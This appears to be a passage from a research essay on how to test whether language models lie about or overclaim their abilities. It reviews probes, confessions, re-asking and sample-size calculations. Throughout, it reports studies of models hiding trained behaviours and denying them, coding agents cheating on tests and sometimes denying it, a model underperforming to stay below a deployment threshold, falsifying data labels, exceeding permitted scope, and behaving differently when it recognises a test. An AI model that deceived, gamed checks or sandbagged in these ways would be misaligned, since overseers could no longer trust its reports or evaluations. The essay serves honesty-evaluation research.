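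Smith and colleagues start with examples from animals, such as a stick insect, which misleads predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or may have learned only that whining opens the door. What the dog does when its owner is plainly skeptical gives some evidence of which it is. Smith and colleagues see the same ambiguity in a model that learned to summarize loan applications. Its training rewarded bias against some nationalities, but a monitor penalized any mention of nationality, so the model described applicants of those nationalities in more critical language. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or just picked up a habit of writing that way.

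Role-play also makes lies harder to identify. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks whether classified documents are secure after an incident. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, which MASK would count as dishonest. But the model also narrated its posture and tone of voice, as if it were writing a story.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They think the first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its false answer was honest. A prompt such as "You are an expert programmer" could likewise make a model sincerely overrate itself in a test of overclaiming.

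In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) respond with a weaker standard. They look for "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes are false, and don't try to establish intent. They accept three kinds of evidence of belief: the conversation establishes the fact, the model gives the opposite answer once the pressure is gone, or the model must have learned the fact to do well in training. The first kind suits agents, because their tool results often contradict their reports.

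Smith and colleagues considered this approach and expect role-play and shifting beliefs to cause similar problems for it. A knowing falsehood is not necessarily a lie, since actors on stage say things they know are false without lying. Most research on "lie detection" in models tests for knowing falsehoods, so even a perfect detector of this kind would not reveal the motive.

In their own view, though, a model has a belief to the extent that attributing that belief to it helps predict what it does. A tester can therefore check whether assuming the model knew it couldn't do the task helps predict anything it does besides make the claim.

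### Asking again without the pressure

The simplest check is to ask a model the same question in a neutral setting, as MASK does, and treat consistent answers as its belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a multiple-choice question only if the model chose the same letter ten times out of ten. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers from the model in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant.

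Repeating a question more times makes it easier to rule out guessing. A model that answers a yes-or-no question at random will give the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time, five times in a row 6% of the time, and ten times in a row 0.2% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the model tends to say yes, so the tester should also rephrase the question and reverse it.

A bigger problem is that a neutral prompt removes only the stated incentive. If training has taught a model to claim abilities, it may claim them in ten out of ten answers, and the tester will record a trained habit as a belief.

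Neutral questions can miss much of what a model knows, as tests of censored models show. Some Chinese developers train their models to avoid or deny facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on such subjects and compared the answers with more than 1,500 checked facts. Over ten ordinary answers to each question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 26% of the facts. After training on general examples of honesty, none of them about the censored subjects, it revealed 73%, so it must already have had that information.

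Two other methods also worked well. One put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the real question, and the other had the model continue plain text instead of replying in a chat. Both carried over to three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. No method removed every falsehood.

Filling the context with ordinary chat also helped, so some of these methods may work by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. The methods show that the model has the information, but not that it accessed it when it said something false. They also suit facts better than abilities, because a model's training text may describe what happened in 1989 but can't contain the model's own success rate on a future task.

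### Reading the activations

Researchers can also use a probe, a classifier trained on a model's internal activations. In principle, a probe could detect a falsehood that can't be detected from the text. But it may instead learn to detect something that merely accompanies falsehood in its training examples.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) offers a clean test of whether a probe can tell false denials of knowledge from honest ones. When Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about hazardous subjects, it sometimes replied "I do not know the answer." It had shown elsewhere that it did know in 78 of these cases, but not in the other 112. Because the replies are worded identically, a probe can't use the wording to separate them. A probe built from role-played denials of knowledge flagged 88% of the false denials in the wider test, but also 95% of the honest ones.

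They then built a detector from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. On the identical sentences, its AUROC for telling false denials from honest ones was 0.79 for Llama and 0.84 for Mistral. Nearly all random directions in the activations scored below 0.73 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral. The detector barely beat this baseline on Qwen and did not beat it on Gemma, which had only 34 false denials to test. Since the false and honest denials answered different questions, the detector may partly have picked up on differences between the questions.

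von Klinski and colleagues tested earlier probes on models playing characters such as flat-earthers. A probe that reads the model's response to "Did you lie?" had an AUROC of 0.90 when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from a character. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer under the character's prompt, it fell to 0.33, which is worse than guessing.

Many probes turned out to track whether the model followed instructions. In one test, the researchers told the model to give the answer to a sum in square brackets, and they paired a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes rated the wrong answers in square brackets as more truthful. This is a serious flaw for studying incentives, because the prompt often seems to call for an overclaim. The researchers' own probe, trained to avoid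 this confusion, scored 0.98 on the characters, though other confusions may remain.

### Detectors on models with verified beliefs

A lie detector's score means little if the models in the test believed the false statements they made. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 models of their own, starting from two Qwen models. Each had a hidden behavior, such as doing badly on mathematics questions in English, and denied it when asked. They kept only denials in which the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the behavior.

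They compared detectors on these models and on the original Qwen models, which they prompted to lie. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly identified as honest, so 0.5 is chance.

| What the detector reads | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Activations at the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
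| Leaning toward yes or no on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the researchers had selected those lies because the reasoning gave them away, which favors this method. The other detectors lost less when judged by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff. The first detector's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of its problem was a cutoff that no longer fit. Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in how an earlier published probe set its cutoff and found that it caught 73% of deceptive answers, not the reported 96%.

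Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with larger probes and 163,016 training transcripts. They tested seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own, and their probes had AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight. However, they kept only the lies that a monitor could recognize from the reasoning, which may have made the task easier. They did about as well with a much simpler method, in which they asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and measured how strongly it leaned toward saying it hadn't. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for one of their best probes.

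That probe scored only 0.63 on the model that hid its mathematical ability, but 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behavior. The researchers suspect that without the example, the model didn't believe it had the behavior, which would mean the label was wrong rather than the probe. This could well be true, but when a detector and a label disagree, a tester needs a third source of evidence to tell which one failed.

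Context also mattered for a model the researchers had trained to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users, with whom it behaved normally. Perhaps the model believed it had the goal only when the goal was active.

Another kind of probe tests for knowledge instead of lying. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique in which investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among false ones and look for signs of recognition. The probe identifies which option in a multiple-choice question the model recognizes as correct. On questions that eight models knew but had been told to answer wrongly, it picked the right option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions they didn't know, it picked the right option 28%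 to 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

This is useful for underclaims, because it separates a model that won't answer from one that can't. It is less useful for overclaims. If a model claims to know an answer and the probe finds no recognition, the claim is probably false, but it may be a mistake rather than a lie. Dingeto also warns that a model trained to evade the probe could defeat it.

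### Taking actions as evidence

People's actions often reveal their beliefs, and Smith and colleagues suggest that agents offer more of this evidence than chatbots. One of Cooney and colleagues' models had learned to believe that its user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When the user asked it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. The researchers used such tasks to check that the belief extended beyond the training examples. The gender models built on Qwen 3.6 behaved as intended in 78% of cases, and those built on Qwen 3.5 in 60%.

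A tester can establish whether a coding agent cheated by giving it a task whose tests contradict each other. No honest solution can pass them all, so a model that passes has cheated, and the tester can then ask whether it did. Six leading models each faced 103 such tasks in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 95, GPT-5.4 passed 83 and GLM-5.1 passed 78. When asked, they admitted cheating every time, except for one evasive answer from GLM-5.1. The other three models passed 11 tasks between them, and Grok 4.20 denied cheating on three of the five it passed.

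The admissions suggest confusion about what the task allowed rather than a plan to conceal the cheating. But we can't tell from them whether the models would have mentioned it unasked, and the agents in OverclaimBench often left out what they hadn't done. Even the denials may be sincere, because the question used the term "reward hacking", and a model that altered a contradictory test might think it had fixed a bug. Asking "Did you change the tests?" would leave less room for disagreement about words.

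To test whether a model believes its own claim of ability, a tester can give it a choice in which acting on a false claim would lower the score. Ackerman's Delegate Game does this by letting the model either answer a problem itself or hand it to a teammate. If the model says it can solve a problem but then delegates it, that is some evidence that it doubted its claim, provided it was trying to raise the team's score. It may instead have delegated because the prompt made delegation sound cooperative, so the tester should check that its choices change when the teammate gets better or worse.

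### Asking for a report scored only on honesty

A tester could also just ask the model, if there were a way to make honesty earn the highest reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains how the company's separate reward for confessions is meant to do this. After the model answers, it receives a request to list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it met each one, and note any uncertainties. Admitting a fault in this confession doesn't lower the score of the original answer.

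In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. Because that total includes cases in which the model behaved well, the share of its misbehavior that it failed to confess is higher. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half the cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why they expect a model that cheats on a task not to cheat on its confession too. Solving a hard problem may be nearly impossible, but admitting to a shortcut is easy, and so is checking the admission. Even if a false confession would fool the grader half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average as long as the grader accepts honest confessions more than half the time.

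One experiment deliberately used a grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write the required word count after each sentence, whether or not the count was right, and the grader accepted it. The same weak grader scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until they reported nearly all of the model's failures.

OpenAI reports that almost all of the missed confessions came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or an error the model hadn't noticed. This would make confessions a good way to separate lies from mistakes, since a model can confess only what it recognizes. But a missing confession could also be a second lie, and a model that confesses may have found the error only when the request made it check. To show that the model knew earlier, the tester needs something the model wrote before making the claim. In the word-count example, the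 model had already written in its reasoning that its counts might not be exact.

Confessions can also leave out the motive. In one test, the model is told that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%. Training seemed to make confessions worse on this test. In most of the apparent failures, though, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit.

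Models without this training can be poor at confessing. Casademunt and colleagues asked their two censored models whether their last answer had contained anything inaccurate or biased. Qwen3-32B did fairly well, with some false alarms, but Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. Both were much more accurate when the researchers presented the answer as another model's, and came close to GPT-4.1 mini, which isn't censored. Probes did about as well on the smaller model and worse on the larger one.

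The researchers didn't test these detectors on the three larger models. Hollinsworth and colleagues later used the same 90 questions to test their own probes on six models, and got AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest. They left out answers that were neither clearly true nor clearly false, so detecting lies would be harder in ordinary use.

### Habit or disposition

If a model says things that conflict with what it knows, it may have a general willingness to deceive, or it may have picked up a separate habit in each kind of task. Training can help distinguish these possibilities. If training a model on falsehoods in one task also makes it dishonest in unrelated tasks, the training has probably affected something general.

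In one such test, Qwen 2.5 32B read 400 blog posts, argued for the gender of each author and committed to an answer, which was wrong 29% of the time. One copy then trained on arguments that had reached the right answer and another on arguments that had reached the wrong one. In a second version, the reasoning stayed the same and only the final answer changed. The copies then answered questions about censored subjects in Chinese politics. Training reduced their use of the official line by about 14 percentage points, whether the answers in training had been true or false. Gemma 3 27B gave the same result.

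A wrong answer may just be a mistake, so a stricter version used 34 persuasive but false arguments. A probe on the model's activations recovered the author's true gender in 74% of these cases. Training on them made the model give the official line slightly more often on the censored subjects, but it didn't change the results on MASK.

These results fit the idea that a model can learn to say false things in one setting without becoming generally deceptive. If overclaiming works this way, a developer might have to correct it task by task, and a model that reports its file reviews honestly could still exaggerate its test results.

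The evidence is thin, however. With 34 cases, the 74% could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 85%, and guessing would get 50%. The probe was also trained on the writers' real genders, so it may have found clues to gender that carried over from the text into the activations, even if the model had drawn no conclusion from them. The model's training was short, used one kind of question and never rewarded it for keeping a secret. Smith and colleagues note that narrow training can sometimes make bad behavior spread widely. Months of training in which agents repeatedly gain from hiding unfinished work could have a different effect, which this experiment didn't test.

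## What a null result under a weak incentive can show

Suppose a tester picks 100 tasks that a model fails and asks about each one, "Can you do this?" The model says "I can" for five. In fresh conversations, the tester promises a point for every "I can", and the model again says it for five. This is a null result, meaning the test found no effect of the reward. The model may be honest, but null results have at least five other explanations.

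| Explanation | What would separate it from the rest |
|---|---|
| The model is honest | It follows the same points when that takes no false claim, knows which tasks it fails, shows no sign of recognizing a test, and still doesn't overclaim as the reward grows |
| The reward meant nothing to it | Its choices don't change when the same points reward something harmless, such as one of two equally good layouts |
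| It recognized a test | Its reasoning mentions testing, or the result changes in a more realistic setting |
| It already overclaims without a reward | The rate under the neutral prompt is high, so it has little room to rise |
| It can't judge its own ability | Its forecasts have an AUROC near 0.5, or the reward does work on claims it can check, such as whether it opened a file |
| The sample was too small | The confidence interval still includes a large effect |

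No single check proves that a model is honest, but the evidence for honesty gets stronger as the tester rules out other explanations for the null result. Even then, the evidence applies only to rewards no larger than those offered in the test.

A reward for saying "I can" may not distinguish a model that habitually overclaims from one that misjudges its ability, because it changes only answers that would otherwise have been "I can't". If a model already says "I can" to 95 of the 100 tasks, the reward can add at most five claims. The agents in OverclaimBench misled in about 80% of their incomplete reviews with no stated reward, so a reward could not have raised that rate much. Rewarding accurate answers instead may separate the two cases, because only a model that knows which tasks it fails can earn points by saying so.

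### Whether promises and threats register

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and solving small Sudoku puzzles. Each model did each task 20 times with each prompt. One prompt promised "a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer", and another said there was no pay. Accuracy was 68.6% with the promise and 68.1% without it. When the prompt also told the model that it was a human participant, accuracy was 68.6% either way.

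Each prompt produced 3,680 answers, so a rough 95% interval for the effect of the promise runs from −1.6 to +2.6 points. The paper prints several p-values above 1, which is impossible, but the averages don't depend on them. The effect on individual models was larger, up to 7.5 points on average across the tasks, but in no consistent direction.

The experiment left little room for extra effort, though. Every prompt already told the model to be as accurate as possible. The models averaged at least 90% on four of the tasks, and several scored zero on Sudoku or counting. Belotti and colleagues also marked a response wrong if it and its reasoning together exceeded 2,048 tokens (word fragments), so a model that tried to earn the bonus by thinking longer could have run out of space. They argue that models have no effort to adjust, because each query triggers a fixed process. That is hard to reconcile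 with reasoning models, which think longer on some prompts than others.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested larger promises, along with threats, in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025). They added sentences to hard multiple-choice questions, either offering a tip of $1,000 or a trillion dollars or threatening to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. They tested five models, now old, on 198 science questions and 100 engineering questions, and ran each question 25 times under each prompt.

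Neither tips nor threats had a meaningful overall effect on accuracy, but two prompts did change some scores. A prompt in which the model needed money for its mother's cancer treatment raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the engineering questions by nearly 10 points. An email prompt threatening to shut the model down lowered both Gemini models' scores because they responded to the email instead of the question.

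On individual questions, accuracy rose by as much as 36 points and fell by as much as 35. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 trials will differ by at least 36 points about 1.5% of the time, and nearly 8,000 such comparisons are possible on the science questions alone.

### Effort and honesty

These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show how a reward affects honesty. A bonus for correct answers rewards the model for something it was already trying to do, and if it is already doing its best, its accuracy can't rise, however much it responds to the bonus. Overclaiming takes no extra ability, so a model could get no more questions right for $1,000 and still say "I can" more often for a single point. It could also think longer to earn a bonus but refuse to make a false claim for one.

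Stated payoffs changed what models said in the cheap-talk game but had little effect in the January 2026 penalty test. Ahmed and colleagues tried praise for caution or competence, which had no clear effect. A tester therefore has to check whether the reward affects the particular model with the particular prompt.

### When the model recognizes a test

Current models often recognize that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's reasoning showed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at the "xhigh" reasoning setting and 50.6% at "max". For GPT-5.5, the figure was 27.7% at "xhigh". Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence about the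 model's alignment. Ivanov, in *igor ivanov s shortform*, quotes a similar judgment from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

The trend has continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released in November, reports as a main finding that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware, sometimes without saying so. GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, so greater awareness doesn't guarantee more honest reporting, even in tests.

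If a model is aware that it is being tested for overclaiming, that awareness would most likely hide an effect. A promise of a point for every "I can" looks like a test of honesty, and a model that recognizes the test may claim less than it would with a real customer. The neutral prompt doesn't include the promise, so awareness may rise only in the reward condition.

Suppose a model makes false claims on 10% of tasks under the neutral prompt. When offered a reward, it makes false claims on 20% of tasks if it believes the offer and on none if it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in half of the conversations with a reward, its overall rate with a reward is also 10%. The tester sees no effect, even though the reward doubled the rate of false claims when the model believed the offer.

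A model that thinks it is taking an exam that rewards confidence may instead claim more in both conditions. OpenAI notes that a model can behave carelessly because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment. In simulated cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope. The institute couldn't tell how far this depended on the model's suspicion that the targets were simulated.

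Some experiments have directly altered a model's awareness of being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, misaligned behavior increased in some cases. The model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a discussion on FAR.AI's website, a speaker says that covert behavior increased when researchers removed the parts of a model's reasoning text in which it recognized the evaluation.

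The simplest check is to count how often the model's reasoning mentions a test in each condition, but this misses awareness that the model doesn't write down. OpenAI studies a broader category, metagaming, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight outside the task. It warns that this reasoning may not remain visible as training continues.

Leaving out the conversations that mention a test can help, but the reward itself may have prompted those mentions. The remaining conversations may then differ between conditions for reasons unrelated to honesty. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, the reduction was about 57%. Awareness that the models wrote down therefore doesn't explain the improvement,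 but awareness they didn't write down still could.

### How many trials a null result needs

If a model overclaims with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no overclaims in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for the true rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

No overclaims in 50 trials still allows a true rate of 5.8%, and none in 300 allows 1%.

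A small test can miss rare behavior. In a simulated research task that Apollo ran, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would find nothing 60% of the time. Apollo did another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. The model falsified no labels in those runs, compared with about 34 cases expected at the earlier rate. Only a very large test could have found this difference. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so even a test of ten runs would almost certainly have found the behavior.

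To find out whether a reward raises the rate, a tester has to compare two conditions. The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of trials needed in each condition is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate without the reward and p₂ is the rate with it.

| Rate without the reward | Rate with the reward | Trials per condition |
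|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,320 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 20% | about 70 |
| 50% | 55% | about 1,560 |

In the opening example, the tester used 100 tasks per condition. If the reward had doubled the rate from 5% to 10%, the test would have detected the change only about a quarter of the time. The observed rate was 5% in both conditions, so the difference was zero, with a rough 95% interval of −6 to +6 points. With 430 tasks per condition and the same rates, the interval would be about −3 to +3 points, narrow enough to rule out a doubling.

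### Repeated samples of one prompt

These calculations assume independent trials, which repeating one prompt doesn't provide. Suppose a model always overclaims on one task in 20 and never on the others. A tester who picks one task at random and asks about it 300 times has a 95% chance of seeing no overclaims, and might conclude that the rate is below 1%. Asking once about each of 300 different tasks would produce about 15 overclaims.

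Belotti and colleagues note that separate calls to a model are independent by design. The randomness within each call is independent, but repeated answers to one question still depend on that question. Ahmed and colleagues fixed the random seed, which determines the model's random choices, and found that repeated runs were identical, so the repetition added nothing.

To correct for repetition, a tester can divide the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of answers per prompt, and ρ measures how alike the answers to one prompt are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ten prompts get 30 answers each and ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 15.5, so the 300 answers are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. If none of the answers overclaims, the true rate could still be as high as about 15%, compared with about 1% if all 300 were independent.

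The Wharton tests ran each prompt 4,950 times in total, but on only 198 different science questions. The useful sample size for predicting the effect on new questions is between those two numbers.

If a test words the reward in only one way, the result may also depend on that wording. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that politeness in the prompt helped on some questions and hurt on others, and that it was hard to know in advance which. A tester who can collect 300 answers learns more from 300 tasks spread over ten wordings than from repeating a few prompts many times.

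### A test that could have found an effect

A stronger test would offer rewards of several sizes. If overclaiming stays flat across all of them, the null result is much more convincing than one from a single small reward. If overclaiming rises only at the largest reward, a test with only a small reward would have missed it. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) used tips of $1, $10, $100 and $1,000, along with a prompt that said there would be no tip.

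Larger sums aren't necessarily stronger incentives, however, because a model can't collect $1 or $1,000 and has good reason to disbelieve a promise of a trillion dollars. The tester could instead vary something with consequences inside the test, such as the share of the final score that depends on claiming knowledge or ability, or the model's chance of getting the next job. The scoring rule with a bonus, described earlier, lets the tester set the exact gain from exaggerating.

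The strength of a goal can also vary. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that goals in the system prompt significantly influenced the model's deceptive behavior. One of its strong goal prompts begins "Your only goal is X". Because this wording is partly an order, the test needs matching prompts that give the same goal but where overclaiming gains nothing.

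The tester also needs to check that the model understood the payoff. In a separate conversation, the tester can show the model the rules and ask how many points each answer would earn. Without this check, a model that misunderstood the rules, as Llama-3.3-70B apparently did in the cheap-talk game, could be mistaken for one that resisted the reward.

A model can understand a reward without acting on it, so the tester should also offer the same points for a harmless choice. If the model normally picks each of two layouts half the time, but picks one of them 95% of the time when it earns a point, the offer clearly affected its behavior. The model may have taken the points as a hint about what the user wanted, but such a hint could also affect its claims about ability. If the points don't change which layout it picks, a null result on overclaiming is almost no evidence about its honesty.

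A positive control shows whether the test can detect the effect of a reward. The control has to be a model that overclaims more when the prompt offers a reward, because one that always overclaims would show only that the scoring recognizes false claims.

Cooney and colleagues trained models that come close to this. One subtly promotes itself over its competitors, and another invents citations when it answers questions about AI safety. A third gives uncritical praise when cues in the conversation suggest that the user is an Anthropic researcher, and balanced feedback otherwise.

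Their method could produce a model that overclaims only for a reward. They wrote a system prompt describing each hidden behavior and had another model generate about 2,000 questions, some designed to trigger the behavior and others to show when it should not appear. They collected the original model's answers under that system prompt, had a third model make small corrections, and then trained the original model on the corrected answers with the system prompt removed. For an overclaiming test, the questions that should not trigger the behavior would be the same tasks with no reward offered.

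Training several versions of this control to make false claims 5, 10 or 20 percentage points more often when offered a reward would show the smallest effect the test can detect. This estimate would still be imperfect, because a model trained to react to the word "points" may react more predictably than one that learned to seek rewards in ordinary training. The test would also look more sensitive than it is if the control recognized tests less often than the model under study.

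More realistic scenarios can reduce evaluation awareness. Anthropic tried two methods in Petri, its tool for automated tests of model behavior: rewriting scenarios to make them more plausible, and using a classifier to judge their realism. Both lowered the rate of evaluation awareness in tests on ten models.

OpenAI simulated coding work using real tasks. It kept the earlier conversation from each internal session, had the new model write the final turn, and used another model to simulate the tools. A judge that had to identify the original session picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Even so, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models.

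The same approach would suit a test of overclaiming. A tester could take real sessions in which an agent has left some work unfinished and add one message before the final report. The message would say either that a client is about to decide whether to keep using the agent or that the client has already decided. The stakes would then resemble those an agent could face at work.

The tester should write down the prediction before collecting any answers, as Belotti and colleagues did by registering their plan. For a null result, the plan should include the smallest effect that would matter and the number of tasks needed to detect it. If the tester chooses five points, they can conclude that there is no important effect only if the whole confidence interval lies below five. The opening example fails this standard because its interval extends to six. The plan should also define what counts as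 failing the comprehension check or the positive control. Otherwise, whether the tester likes the result could influence whether they blame the test or ignore a failed check.

### What a weak test says about everyday use

A defender of the weak test could reply that everyday incentives are weak too. Most users don't offer a chatbot anything for claiming an ability, and those who promise a tip make the same kind of offer as the tester. So if a small reward doesn't change the model's claims in the test, it may not change them in practice either.

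This argument fairly supports the narrow conclusion that adding a small promise to an ordinary request probably won't make the model overclaim much more. It holds if the test uses tasks and wording like those in everyday use, the model suspects a test no more than it would with a real user, and the sample is large enough to rule out an effect that matters. The result is useful to a company deciding whether to worry about customers who offer tips, and the model's motive hardly matters for that decision.

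The argument doesn't show that everyday overclaiming is rare, because the incentive from training is present whether or not a user offers anything. Users encounter all of the model's false claims, including those it would make anyway, so the rate under the neutral prompt matters more to them than how much an added incentive changes it. The number of conversations also matters, because finding no false claims in 300 conversations is consistent with a rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 false claims in a million conversations.

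Everyday incentives aren't always weak. A business may tell an agent in its system prompt to win contracts, or keep using the agent only while its reports look successful. Job applicants exaggerated most about the knowledge the job required, and models may likewise respond more to a payoff that depends on the particular claim than to a general offer of points. The business therefore couldn't use a null result from the point-per-claim test to judge whether its agent will exaggerate to win a contract.
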